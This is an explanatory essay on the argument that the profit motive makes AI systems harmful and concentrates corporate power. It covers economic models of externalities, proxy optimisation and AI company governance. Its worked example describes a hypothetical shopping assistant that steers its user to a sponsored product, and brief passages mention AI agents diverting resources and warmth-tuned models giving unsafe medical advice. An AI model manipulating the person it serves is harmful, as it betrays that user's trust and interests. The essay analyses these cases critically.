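# The argument that the profit motive drives AI harms and public disempowerment

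## The argument and the terms it uses

Private companies build most of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people encounter in daily life, such as chatbots, social media feeds, shopping recommendations, and the software that screens job and loan applications. Economists, campaigners and technologists disagree about whether the profit motive makes these systems harmful. Critics argue that companies design them to earn money, that what earns money often differs from what serves the public, and that this difference causes much of the discrimination, surveillance and manipulation associated with AI. They add that the same companies are gaining lasting power over jobs, information and lawmaking, which makes it harder for the public to fix these problems. Others reply that harming people is usually bad for business.

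Both sides rely on two terms. The profit motive is a company's aim of earning more than it spends, which guides what it builds, sells and leaves undone. Public welfare means the gains and losses of everyone affected, including people who never bought the product.

### Five premises and a reply

The critics' argument has five premises:

1. Companies choose what raises their profit.
2. Profit and public welfare diverge under identifiable conditions, for example when a cost falls on someone outside the transaction (an externality).
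3. AI systems that serve the company's objective therefore harm people where those conditions hold.
4. Markets correct too little of this harm.
5. The same companies gain power over work, information and law, so the public loses its means of correction.

Few economists would dispute the first premise. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, observes that mainstream economists, left-wing political theorists and neoliberal thinkers all assume that private companies aim first to maximise profit. If they are right, he argues, a company's ethical commitments are either cosmetic or a means to something else, such as avoiding lawsuits, boycotts or regulation. The premise can also apply to a company that is losing money, because its investors are paying for expected profit. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, noted in its 2025 report *Artificial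 Power* that OpenAI had lost $5 billion yet was valued at $300 billion.

Critics usually accept that companies seek profit but reject premise 4, that markets correct too little. The economist David Autor (2026) makes this objection in a review of a book by Kasy. He argues that companies make innumerable products and consumers refuse the ones they dislike, and he asks why AI should need its own political theory when nobody thinks breakfast cereal does. A company whose product hurts people can expect to lose customers and staff, face lawsuits and fines, and pay more for insurance. If those losses are large enough, the profit motive itself gives the company a reason to avoid harm.

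The two sides disagree about the size of the returned share, which is the fraction of a product's harm that comes back to the company as a cost. Suppose a product would earn $10 million and do $30 million of harm. If the returned share is one tenth, the company bears $3 million, keeps $7 million and goes ahead. If it is one half, the company would bear $15 million, so it drops the product. The decision changes at one third, where the returned harm equals the profit.

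According to Autor, Kasy answers the cereal objection by arguing that AI companies acquired their main raw material outside an ordinary market. They enclosed writing, pictures and personal data that had been open to all, much as landowners once enclosed common fields. Autor finds the comparison persuasive but points out that Kasy does not fully address whether the argument is specific to AI or applies to concentrated corporate power in general. If the argument is general, it could still be true of AI, but the record of markets in other industries would also count as evidence.

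### Who makes the argument

Proponents of the argument stress different premises. Shoshana Zuboff (2019), professor emerita at Harvard Business School, argues that companies such as Google collect more data about their users than their services need, and use the surplus to make predictions of behaviour that they sell to advertisers. Maximilian Kasy argues in *The Means of Prediction* (2025) that the people who control data, computing power, expertise and energy choose objectives for AI that are good for them and often bad for everyone else. The AI Now Institute contends that AI concentrates power in a handful of firms, and that its benefits go to companies instead of workers or the public.

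In *Harms of AI* (2021), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that unregulated AI on its current path may damage competition, privacy, wages and political debate, and that promoting competition may not be enough to contain the damage. He attributes these harms to how companies and governments use the technology, not to the technology itself. Writing a year before the release of ChatGPT, he also cautioned that there was "no conclusive evidence" that the harms were imminent or substantial, a caveat that people who use the essay sometimes overlook. The essay is therefore best read as a set of hypotheses that need to be supported largely by evidence from elsewhere.

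### What an AI system optimises

Textbooks define an AI system as one that takes in data and selects the action with the highest expected score on some measurable objective. Somebody has to pick that objective. Kasy's 2024 paper gives the standard form for a yes-or-no decision such as hiring:

maximise E[ h(X) · (Y − c) ]

Here X is what the employer can observe about an applicant, h(X) is 1 if the system selects that applicant and 0 if not, Y is what the applicant would add to the firm's profits if hired, and c is the wage. E is the average over applicants. The system should hire whenever the predicted Y exceeds c. The formula does not include what happens to rejected applicants.

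Economists who want to judge the same system from the public's side write a different expression. They give each affected person i a level of welfare, V<sub>i</sub>, and a weight, ω<sub>i</sub>, and add up the changes:

change in public welfare = Σ ω<sub>i</sub> · (change in V<sub>i</sub>)

The decision rule that scores highest on the employer's formula may not score highest on this one. The weights are also a moral choice. Kasy notes that a plain sum of dollars gives an extra dollar for a billionaire the same weight as an extra dollar for someone who is starving.

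The objective is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants. Social media companies, for example, tune their feeds to clicks and time spent. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn first to predict the next word in a text and then to produce answers that human raters score highly. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026) argues that the owner influences the model mainly in the second stage, by setting the criteria for the ratings. It is less clear whether his account extends to chatbots and to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, a review of Kasy's book, objects that the book's focus on prediction leaves questions about both open.

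A system that optimises a proxy also ignores any consequence that nobody measures, and Kasy points out that this problem grows as the system gets better at optimising. Similarly, when schools pay teachers by test scores, teachers teach to the test.

### Two meanings of misalignment

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects others. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

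Korinek and Balwit use two examples to distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves out race because he wants no racial bias. The program still infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. He got what he wanted, so the failure is one of social alignment. Korinek and Balwit then change the example so that Mark had not foreseen the polarisation and is dismayed by it. The same software with the same effects is now a failure of direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal.

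Ted needs better engineering, but that would only make the untroubled Mark's system more effective. Changing Mark's behaviour takes law, taxes, social pressure or a loss of customers. The argument about profit mostly concerns cases like Mark's, in which the system works as intended and harms other people.

Korinek and Balwit's standard of social alignment allows some harm to outsiders. For example, a firm that improves its product takes sales from its rivals, and most societies allow that. Korinek and Balwit also do not assume that society can rank every outcome, because people disagree and no voting rule reliably turns their views into one consistent ordering. They rely instead on a partial ranking that covers the matters on which nearly everyone agrees. A charge of social misalignment is therefore stronger on those matters than on ones that divide the public.

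### Bias, unequal outcomes and unlawful discrimination

Ted's program was "biased" in the everyday sense. Statisticians use the word more narrowly to mean a systematic error, such as the one that arises when a model is too simple to capture the real relationship between its inputs and the outcome. A model can have this kind of error equally for every group, and a model without it can still produce very unequal outcomes.

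For example, suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 80 in one group and 60 in the other would repay a loan, perhaps because the second group has less family wealth to fall back on. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve only the applicants who would repay. The groups' approval rates would then differ by 20 percentage points, even though the model made no errors.

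A gap like this is not necessarily unlawful. Discrimination law in the United States has traditionally recognised two routes to liability. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means that a rule or model is neutral on its face but leaves a protected group worse off. A gap alone does not settle a disparate impact case. In employment law, the employer can answer that the practice serves a genuine business need. The worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, such as another model that meets the same need with a smaller gap.

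Predictive parity, one of computer scientists' tests of fairness, requires that the people a system selects perform equally well on average whichever group they come from. The perfect lending model passes, since everyone it approves repays. Kasy shows more generally that when outcomes are perfectly predictable, the profit-maximising rule satisfies predictive parity and several related tests, however unequal the result. He traces such tests to the economist Gary Becker's work of 1957, which in effect treated discrimination as a departure from profit maximisation. On that definition, a lender who turns away good customers out of prejudice loses money, so the profit motive works against discrimination. But the profit motive can just as well produce unequal welfare.

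### A worked example: the shopping assistant

Profit is revenue minus cost. Consumer surplus, the buyer's counterpart to profit, is the most a buyer would have paid for a product minus the price. Someone who values a pair of headphones at $100 and pays $60 has a surplus of $40.

A hypothetical AI shopping assistant is free to use and earns its operator commissions from sellers. A user asks it for the best headphones for her needs. The best pair for her sells for $60, is worth $100 to her, and earns the operator a $2 commission. A sponsored pair sells for $80, is worth $90 to her, and earns the operator $8. Each pair costs $50 to make. The operator has told the assistant to maximise commissions, so it recommends the sponsored pair, and she buys it.

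| Who gains | Best-fitting pair | Sponsored pair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer (consumer surplus) | $40 | $10 | −$30 |
| Maker of the best-fitting pair | $8 | $0 | −$8 |
| Maker of the sponsored pair | $0 | $22 | +$22 |
| Operator of the assistant | $2 | $8 | +$6 |
| Total | $50 | $40 | −$10 |

The assistant has done exactly what its owner wanted, which Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment. But it has failed its user and, if everyone's gains and losses are added up in dollars, the public. Most of the buyer's loss is a transfer to the maker of the sponsored pair. Nobody gains the other $10, because the sponsored headphones suit her less well and cost no less to produce.

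Whether the sponsored recommendation counts as an improvement depends on whose gains are included. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a technical paper on placing advertisements in chatbot answers, defines "social welfare" as the combined gains of advertisers and the platform. By that measure, the sponsored recommendation raises social welfare from $10 to $30. The paper requires advertisements to fit what the user is looking for, but leaves her surplus out of the total.

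Steering earns the operator $6 a sale, so it stops being profitable once more than one fifth of the buyer's $30 loss comes back to the operator. This could happen through lost trust. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a study of how chatbot companies combine advertising with subscriptions, warns that a sponsored comparison may favour a product that fits the user less well, and that concern about commercial influence may weaken trust in the answer. Users can also protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that, in tests of twelve language models, a short added request from the user, about thirty tokens (word fragments) long, removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in every model, except when the sponsored products were themselves harmful. For those products, the paper supports a role for policy. The request also helps only buyers who know to make it, and the audience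 is large. In a 2025 survey cited in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, 57% of users had asked a language model about products and services.

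## How profit and public welfare come apart

### When profit serves the public

The profit motive serves the public under some conditions. The best-known statement of those conditions is the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s. *Are Markets Efficient?* (Arteaga, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, 2024) states that under perfect competition, individuals who maximise their own utility and firms that maximise profit bring about a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off.

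The theorem assumes that everything people care about has a market, that prices reflect all costs and benefits, that buyers and sellers know what they are trading, and that no company is large enough to set prices. Under those conditions, a company can make a profit only if buyers value its product more than the labour and materials that went into it, so profit is a sign that it has created value.

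McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, applies similar reasoning to an imagined economy in which machines do all production and management. He treats purchases as votes on what to produce, and sets the economy the goal of maximising consumption weighted by market price. He then uses a theorem by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, which states that a production plan is optimal exactly when intermediate goods, such as car engines, can be priced so that every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Competing profit-seeking agents would push the economy towards the same condition. McAllester concludes that central planning of this kind and profit-seeking production are essentially equivalent, and that either can serve the wants people reveal through their purchases.

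People with more money have more influence over what companies build. Suppose a company can build either an AI tutor, for which 1,000 poor families would each pay $20, or a wine-cellar assistant, for which 50 collectors would each pay $1,000. If the two cost the same to build, the company builds the assistant, because it brings in $50,000 and the tutor only $20,000. McAllester acknowledges that rich people have more "voting power" and suggests that purchases would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, but he then sets fairness aside. The welfare theorem has the same limit. If one person owned everything, the outcome would be Pareto efficient, because any gift to the others would leave the owner with less.

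McAllester's model also includes only goods that people can buy. If a process harms someone in a way that has no price, the harm doesn't affect the plan.

Real markets never meet all of the theorem's conditions, but they might still do well, because the conditions guarantee efficiency but are not required for it. *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2007), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticises people who infer from the long list of conditions that markets cannot be efficient. Critics of AI companies therefore need to identify a particular failure and show that it is large.

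### The precaution test

One way to measure the failure is to ask which precautions a company would take. Let c be the cost of a precaution, H the harm it prevents, and s the returned share of that harm. A company that cares only about profit takes the precaution if

s × H > c

The public as a whole gains from the precaution whenever H > c.

Suppose a safety test costs $4 million and prevents $20 million of harm. Running it would leave society $16 million better off. If the company bears 10% of the harm through lost customers, claims and fines, skipping the test costs it $2 million, which is $2 million less than running it. The company runs the test only when it would bear more than 20% of the harm, because 20% of $20 million is $4 million.

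A company that bears only a small share of the harm it causes can still profit from some precautions. If a $500,000 check prevents $20 million of harm, it pays for itself as long as the company would have borne more than 2.5% of that harm. One would therefore expect companies to take cheap precautions and skip expensive ones, even when the expensive ones would prevent more harm than they cost. Skipping a precaution that would cost $25 million and prevent $20 million of harm serves both profit and public welfare, so it is not evidence of a conflict between them.

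When the harm is uncertain, H is the expected harm, so a 1% chance of a $2 billion accident counts as $20 million. The company's size also matters, because a company with $500 million to lose can pay for at most a quarter of that accident, however strict the courts are.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models companies that deploy AI agents despite the risk of security breaches, and it includes a quantity similar to the returned share. The expected damage to society is (1 + e) · p · L, where p is the probability of a breach, L is the company's own loss, and e is the damage to outsiders as a multiple of that loss. The company bears 1/(1 + e) of the total, so if outsiders lose four times as much as the company, the returned share is 20%. In the model, the risk of a breach makes companies deploy less AI than they would without that risk, but they may still deploy more than is best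 for society.

### Four reasons the returned share can be low

Externalities lower the returned share because the people harmed are often not customers, so they cannot punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the data centres that run AI systems as one of its main examples. In Ohio, the utility AEP told residential customers to expect their electricity bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Utilities also build capacity for data centres that may use less power than expected, and regulators may let them recover the cost from all customers. Ohio has since raised the returned share by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it.

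When a company loses sales to a better product, that is not a market failure, because customers prefer the better product. Some of the rise in electricity bills may be similar, since any large new buyer pushes up the price and the extra money goes to the sellers of power. The cost of unused capacity is a clearer externality, because residents pay for capacity that a data centre's owner asked for and nobody used. Faivre and Cen similarly say that replacing workers with AI is not in itself an externality, although widespread displacement may create one by reducing payroll tax revenue and increasing the need for public support.

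Companies can also cause harm by adding to a risk they all share. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models investors who choose how much AI capacity to install and AI agents that divert some of it from useful services. Additional capacity changes wages and the shared risk in ways that encourage more diversion. An individual investor has no reason to account for this effect, so the private return on extra capacity is higher than the return to society. The result is theoretical and depends on AI agents diverting resources as the model assumes.

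The returned share is also low when buyers cannot observe a product's quality. The economist George Akerlof explained the problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are worth $10,000 to a buyer and the other half are "lemons" worth $2,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $6,000. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they stop selling, and only the lemons remain. A seller gets no reward for improving quality and no penalty for letting it slip until buyers find out.

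*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) describes a user study that simulates a market in which reliable and unreliable AI systems sell at the same price. The researchers vary how much participants learn about the systems. Participants who receive no disclosure have to judge quality from repeated use, which can expose a tool that often makes obvious mistakes but is less helpful when mistakes are rare or hard to recognise.

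Published test scores do not always show customers how reliable a model is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. The tuned models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors that included unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models, so a customer comparing scores would not have seen the difference. By contrast, someone who knowingly buys a cheap, error-prone translation tool does not have this problem, because the low price reflects the low quality.

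Customers sometimes keep using a product they know is harming them, because the supplier has market power or because switching is expensive. Suppose a hospital has connected one company's AI note-taking software to its patient records and would have to spend $500,000 to switch. The hospital will tolerate additional errors costing up to $500,000 before it leaves, and until then the supplier loses no sales.

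A large market share alone does not show that customers are locked in. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,908 American users of AI tools, 81.4% of whom used ChatGPT. But the average respondent used 2.6 tools, and one in ten used at least five. Using several tools made no significant difference to how much people valued access to AI, which the researchers take as a possible sign that the tools are close substitutes for the average user. Lock-in therefore looks weak among ordinary chatbot users. The survey provides little evidence about organisations like the hospital, which may have built their systems around one supplier.

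A final reason is that people make choices they later regret. Someone might open an AI companion app each night intending to spend ten minutes on it, stay for two hours, and wish the next morning that they had gone to sleep. The company earns money from the two hours and loses nothing from the regret unless the user quits. Disappointment alone does not count, since a jobseeker who pays for AI help with an application and does not get the job may still think it was worth trying. Other people's disapproval does not count either if the user is happy with the habit on reflection. This is the hardest of the four failures to establish, because an outsider has to decide whether the user's choice at night or their judgement in the morning better represents what they want.

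### Diffuse, delayed and untraceable harm

Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that, with general-purpose AI, private actors have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The precaution test shows how each of these conditions can matter in the earlier example of a $4 million test that prevents $20 million of harm.

- If the harm is spread evenly over ten million people, each loses $2. Hardly anyone will sue or change supplier over $2, so the returned share may be close to zero even though the total is large.
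- Suppose the harm happens now, but courts make the company pay for half of it ten years later. If the company discounts future costs at 10% a year, the $10 million bill is worth about $3.9 million today, slightly less than the test. The company skips the test even though the courts will eventually return 50% of the harm.
- If victims can prove which system harmed them in only one case in ten, and the company pays in full in those cases, the returned share is 10%.

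Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that someone uses to make intimate images of a person without their consent. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm and may never have used the system. Victims can already sue, but they may not be compensated, because it is often hard to connect a harm to a particular design decision, and responsibility may be split among the developer of the model, the company that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it and the user. The growing use of AI agents that work with less human oversight adds to the uncertainty.

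Developers also keep private much of the information that would help outsiders trace harm, such as what data they used in training and what safety problems they found. They have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but it can also make it harder for victims to prove their case, which lowers the share of the harm that developers pay for. The report says only that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch between companies' incentives and what is best for society, and it does not estimate the size of that mismatch.

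### Profit as a proxy for welfare

A society that relies on profit-seeking companies uses profit as a proxy for public welfare. Economists study such arrangements as principal-agent problems, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose goals may differ. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that aligning AI systems is also a principal-agent problem. This suggests that a result about AI systems might also apply to companies, with the public as the principal and the company as the agent.

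*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an AI system pursues a goal that leaves out some of what people want. In the paper's model, people care about L attributes of the world and prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The system maximizes a goal that includes only J of these attributes, where J is less than L.

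They illustrate the model with a social media feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Welfare is A + B + C + D, and users' limited attention imposes the constraint

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Revenue is far easier to measure than well-being, so the designers tell the system to maximise A + B. The table below shows one possible path, assuming that the feed starts with little revenue and that no attribute can fall below zero.

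| Stage | A | B | C | D | Goal (A + B) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Revenue and engagement rise throughout, but welfare rises and then falls below where it began. At first, large gains in revenue and engagement come with small losses in diversity and well-being. Later, each further gain is smaller and comes with a larger loss. Someone who evaluated the feed halfway through would conclude that optimizing for revenue and engagement was working well.

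Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete goal eventually pushes welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world too far in any direction must be impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the goal must be able to fall low enough to do this. In the table, welfare stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. The proof also assumes that the system keeps optimising until it can do no better and that nobody changes its goal.

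They also show how to avoid the loss. People could require the system to hold the omitted attributes constant, although this is difficult when there are many and nobody has a full list. They could also regularly update the goal to cover whatever matters most at the time, and switch the system off when it stops helping. If the system moves slowly enough and does not waste resources, these updates guarantee improvement up to a point.

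*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about goals defined only by outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal of this kind tends to produce catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results, much as stopping the feed midway would.

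The theorem applies only partly to companies, because profit usually leaves out less than a goal like A + B does. Anything that customers notice and will pay for already affects profit, and so does the returned share of some other effects. Suppose the company that runs the feed bears a fraction s of any loss of diversity or well-being, because dissatisfied users leave. It then maximises A + B + s(C + D). With s at zero, welfare ends at 14.1, as before. At 10% it ends at 15.5, still below the starting point of 16. At 50% it reaches 19.0, close to the maximum of 20. Partial returns raise welfare substantially in this example because the company can adjust the feed gradually. They help less when the decision is all or nothing, as with the safety test, where any share below 20% has no effect.

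Companies also have limited abilities, and governments can change what is profitable. A tax on a harm works like an update to the goal, and a legal limit works like an instruction to hold an attribute constant. Both depend on someone noticing the harm and having the power to act. The theorem is therefore most relevant to unmeasured harms with a returned share near zero, and it becomes more relevant as AI makes companies better at optimising.

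### Good products that companies do not make

Profit can also fall short of welfare because companies do not receive all the benefits they create. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in American business after the Second World War captured only about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations. They captured about 7% at first, but this share shrank by 20% a year as patents expired and competitors copied or improved on the ideas. Drug companies can keep a large part of the gains because patents protect well-defined products, while weather forecasters cannot because the knowledge they use is public.

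Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment, so the 2.2% figure does not mean that innovators lost money. The figure also covers only innovations that someone made, and a useful product may never be made if its developer cannot recover the cost. Suppose an AI tool for detecting crop disease would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $100 million to farmers. If competitors would copy it so quickly that the developer could collect only $5 million, no company that cares only about profit would build it.

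Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Even so, the supplier may invest too little because it is not fully paid for the benefits that a safer model brings to everyone else.

Recent surveys suggest that consumers receive most of the measured gains from generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that in March 2026 the average user would need $124.50 to do so. Across 115 million users and 12 months, that amounts to a consumer surplus of about $172 billion a year. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on these tools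 in 2025. An earlier estimate by Collis, a coauthor of the study, put the American surplus in 2024 at $97 billion against about $7 billion in revenue, which means that consumers received about 93% of the gains.

Nguyen's online tracker, *What is generative AI worth?*, continues the surveys. Its latest estimate puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, up 58% from $116 billion a year earlier. The surplus has grown since March because the number of users grew, even though individual users valued the tools slightly less.

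These figures are strong evidence that AI products benefit many of the people who use them, but they are less informative about public welfare as a whole. Users' valuations vary widely around the average. The median in March was only $11.48 a month, so half of users would have given up AI for about that much or less. The answers are also hypothetical, and the total may be too low because 12% of respondents refused even $500. More importantly for the argument about profit, the estimates leave out harm to third parties and, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, "digital addiction". A person who felt unable to stop using a chatbot might demand a large payment to give it up, and the survey would count this as a large benefit.

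An AI company's profits can leave out some of the harm it does and some of the value it creates, and these two gaps point to different policies. Nottingham's blog post *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* contrasts two approaches. One makes AI companies pay for the harm they do and uses subsidies to support innovation. The other spares them expensive liability because they capture only part of the value they create. Nottingham is drawn to the first because it makes the size of the liability and the subsidy explicit.

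Suppose a product gives its users $50 million of surplus and earns its maker $3 million, but will do $20 million of harm to outsiders unless the company runs a $4 million test. If the company were liable for all of the harm, it would rather run the test than pay damages, but the test would turn its profit into a $1 million loss. It would therefore withdraw the product, and users would lose $50 million. Exempting the company from liability would keep the product on the market but allow the $20 million of harm. A subsidy of slightly more than $1 million, combined with full liability, would keep the product and prevent the harm. If the product earned $6 million, the company could pay for the test without a subsidy. Large benefits to users are therefore a reason to keep a product available, but not a reason to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

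## Whether AI companies put profit first

Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe their AI work as serving humanity, and OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual legal structures meant to hold them to that aim. If those structures work, the critics' first premise, that companies choose what raises their profit, is false for some of the most important AI companies. But the critics' argument allows for executives who care about more than money. It requires only that companies usually choose profit over very expensive precautions, and most of the evidence supports that weaker claim.

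### What the law asks of directors

| Company | Legal form | What directors must pursue | Who can hold them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | Value for shareholders | Shareholders |
| OpenAI before its conversion | Non-profit in control of "capped-profit" subsidiaries | The charity's purpose | Directors and state attorneys general |
| OpenAI now | Public benefit corporation; the non-profit can fire the chief executive | A balance of profit, affected people and a public purpose | Shareholders and the non-profit |
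| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; a trust elects most directors | The same balance | Shareholders and the trust |

In an ordinary corporation such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, shareholders elect the directors and can sue them, but the law still gives directors wide discretion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. An Alphabet director who votes for an expensive safety test can justify it as protecting the company's reputation, and a court is unlikely to object.

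OpenAI started as a charity that ran on donations. When it needed more capital, it created for-profit subsidiaries and let investors earn up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that cap would go to the non-profit. A $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, notes that the size of the cap was not transparent.

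In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its capped-profit business into a public benefit corporation and free it from the non-profit's control. Its leaders said they needed the change to secure more investment. In April 2025 three Nobel laureates and others signed a public letter, *Not for Private Gain*, urging the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan (Weiss, 2026). OpenAI became a public benefit corporation and removed the cap, but the non-profit kept the power to fire the chief executive, according to The Elysian, a newsletter.

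A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. In Delaware, its directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. The law does not rank the three, so directors may put safety ahead of profit. But hardly anyone can make them do so, because outsiders who suffer harm cannot sue to enforce the balance, and courts defer to the directors when shareholders sue.

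Anthropic tries to fill this gap by changing who chooses the directors. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and generally elect a majority of its board. A separate special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to stockholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the first version of the filing, the blogger Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

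It is also unclear who would act if the trustees neglected safety. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. The Harvard chapter points out that shareholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but presumably not those who allow an unsafe but profitable product.

### Whether the structures restrain the companies

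*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a law professor's study published by the AI Now Institute in November 2026, compares the corporate structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies did. The structures differ between companies, and OpenAI's changed over time, so a structure that kept profit from coming first should have led to different conduct. Lévesque finds instead that all three companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest", and attributes this largely to the cost of training and running AI systems, which forces them to keep raising money.

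Anthropic's accounts show how strong that pressure can be. It had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the figures by quarter:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

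The company had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over two decades, that would be about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of its annualized third-quarter revenue. A company with such bills cannot easily stop selling new models for long. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover about three years of such payments.

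Anthropic's accounts also attribute $2 billion of third-quarter costs to a programme that matches employees' charitable donations, which does not look like profit-seeking. Without that non-cash charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The programme may reflect the founders' values, but it may also help the company recruit people who care about charity, and the accounts are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

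Fundraising is weak evidence that a company puts profit first. A company that cared only about its mission would raise the same money if it believed the mission required building leading models. OpenAI's removal of the cap on returns has a more commercial explanation, since it lets investors keep more, although OpenAI could reply that it would otherwise have had less money for its mission. Lévesque's comparison is better evidence about legal structures than about motives. If three different structures lead to similar conduct, the structure probably matters less than the costs and rivals the companies share.

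In *Coming Soon* (2026), the announcement of the study, Lévesque predicts that stock market listings will further weaken AI companies' incentive to put mission above profit, though they also let activists buy shares and require the companies to disclose more. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI has filed confidentially to list its shares too.

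### Amoral drift

The Harvard chapter builds on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who call the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time "amoral drift". Suppose a shareholder owns 1,000 shares, worth $10 each, in a company that avoids polluting a river. A bidder offers $11 a share and plans to pollute. She would give up the extra $1,000 if her choice would save the river, but there are millions of other shares and her choice will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she sells. Directors who foresee this may decide to pollute first, because the higher profit raises the share price and keeps the bidder away.

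OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shareholders when the chapter appeared, and both had already shielded their boards from investors. The chapter argues that they had guarded against the wrong people. Employees and suppliers who own part of an AI company, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", want it to earn more, as shareholders do, but unlike shareholders they can cripple it by leaving.

The argument's main evidence is what happened after OpenAI's non-profit board fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, in November 2023. The board was entitled to fire him, but many employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's computing power, promised all of them jobs. Within days the company had rehired Altman, and most of the directors who fired him soon left. The employees had money at stake. Outside investors had begun to pull out of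 deals to buy their shares, and a sale that closed the following February valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

A commercial motive would explain the employees' threat, but so would loyalty to Altman or a belief that the board had acted badly. The chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened. The episode is stronger evidence about power, because a board with no duty to make a profit could not enforce its decision against people the company needed, whatever their motives. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to fire Altman, later concluded in an article quoted by TIME that self-regulation would be unenforceable "under the pressure of immense profit incentives".

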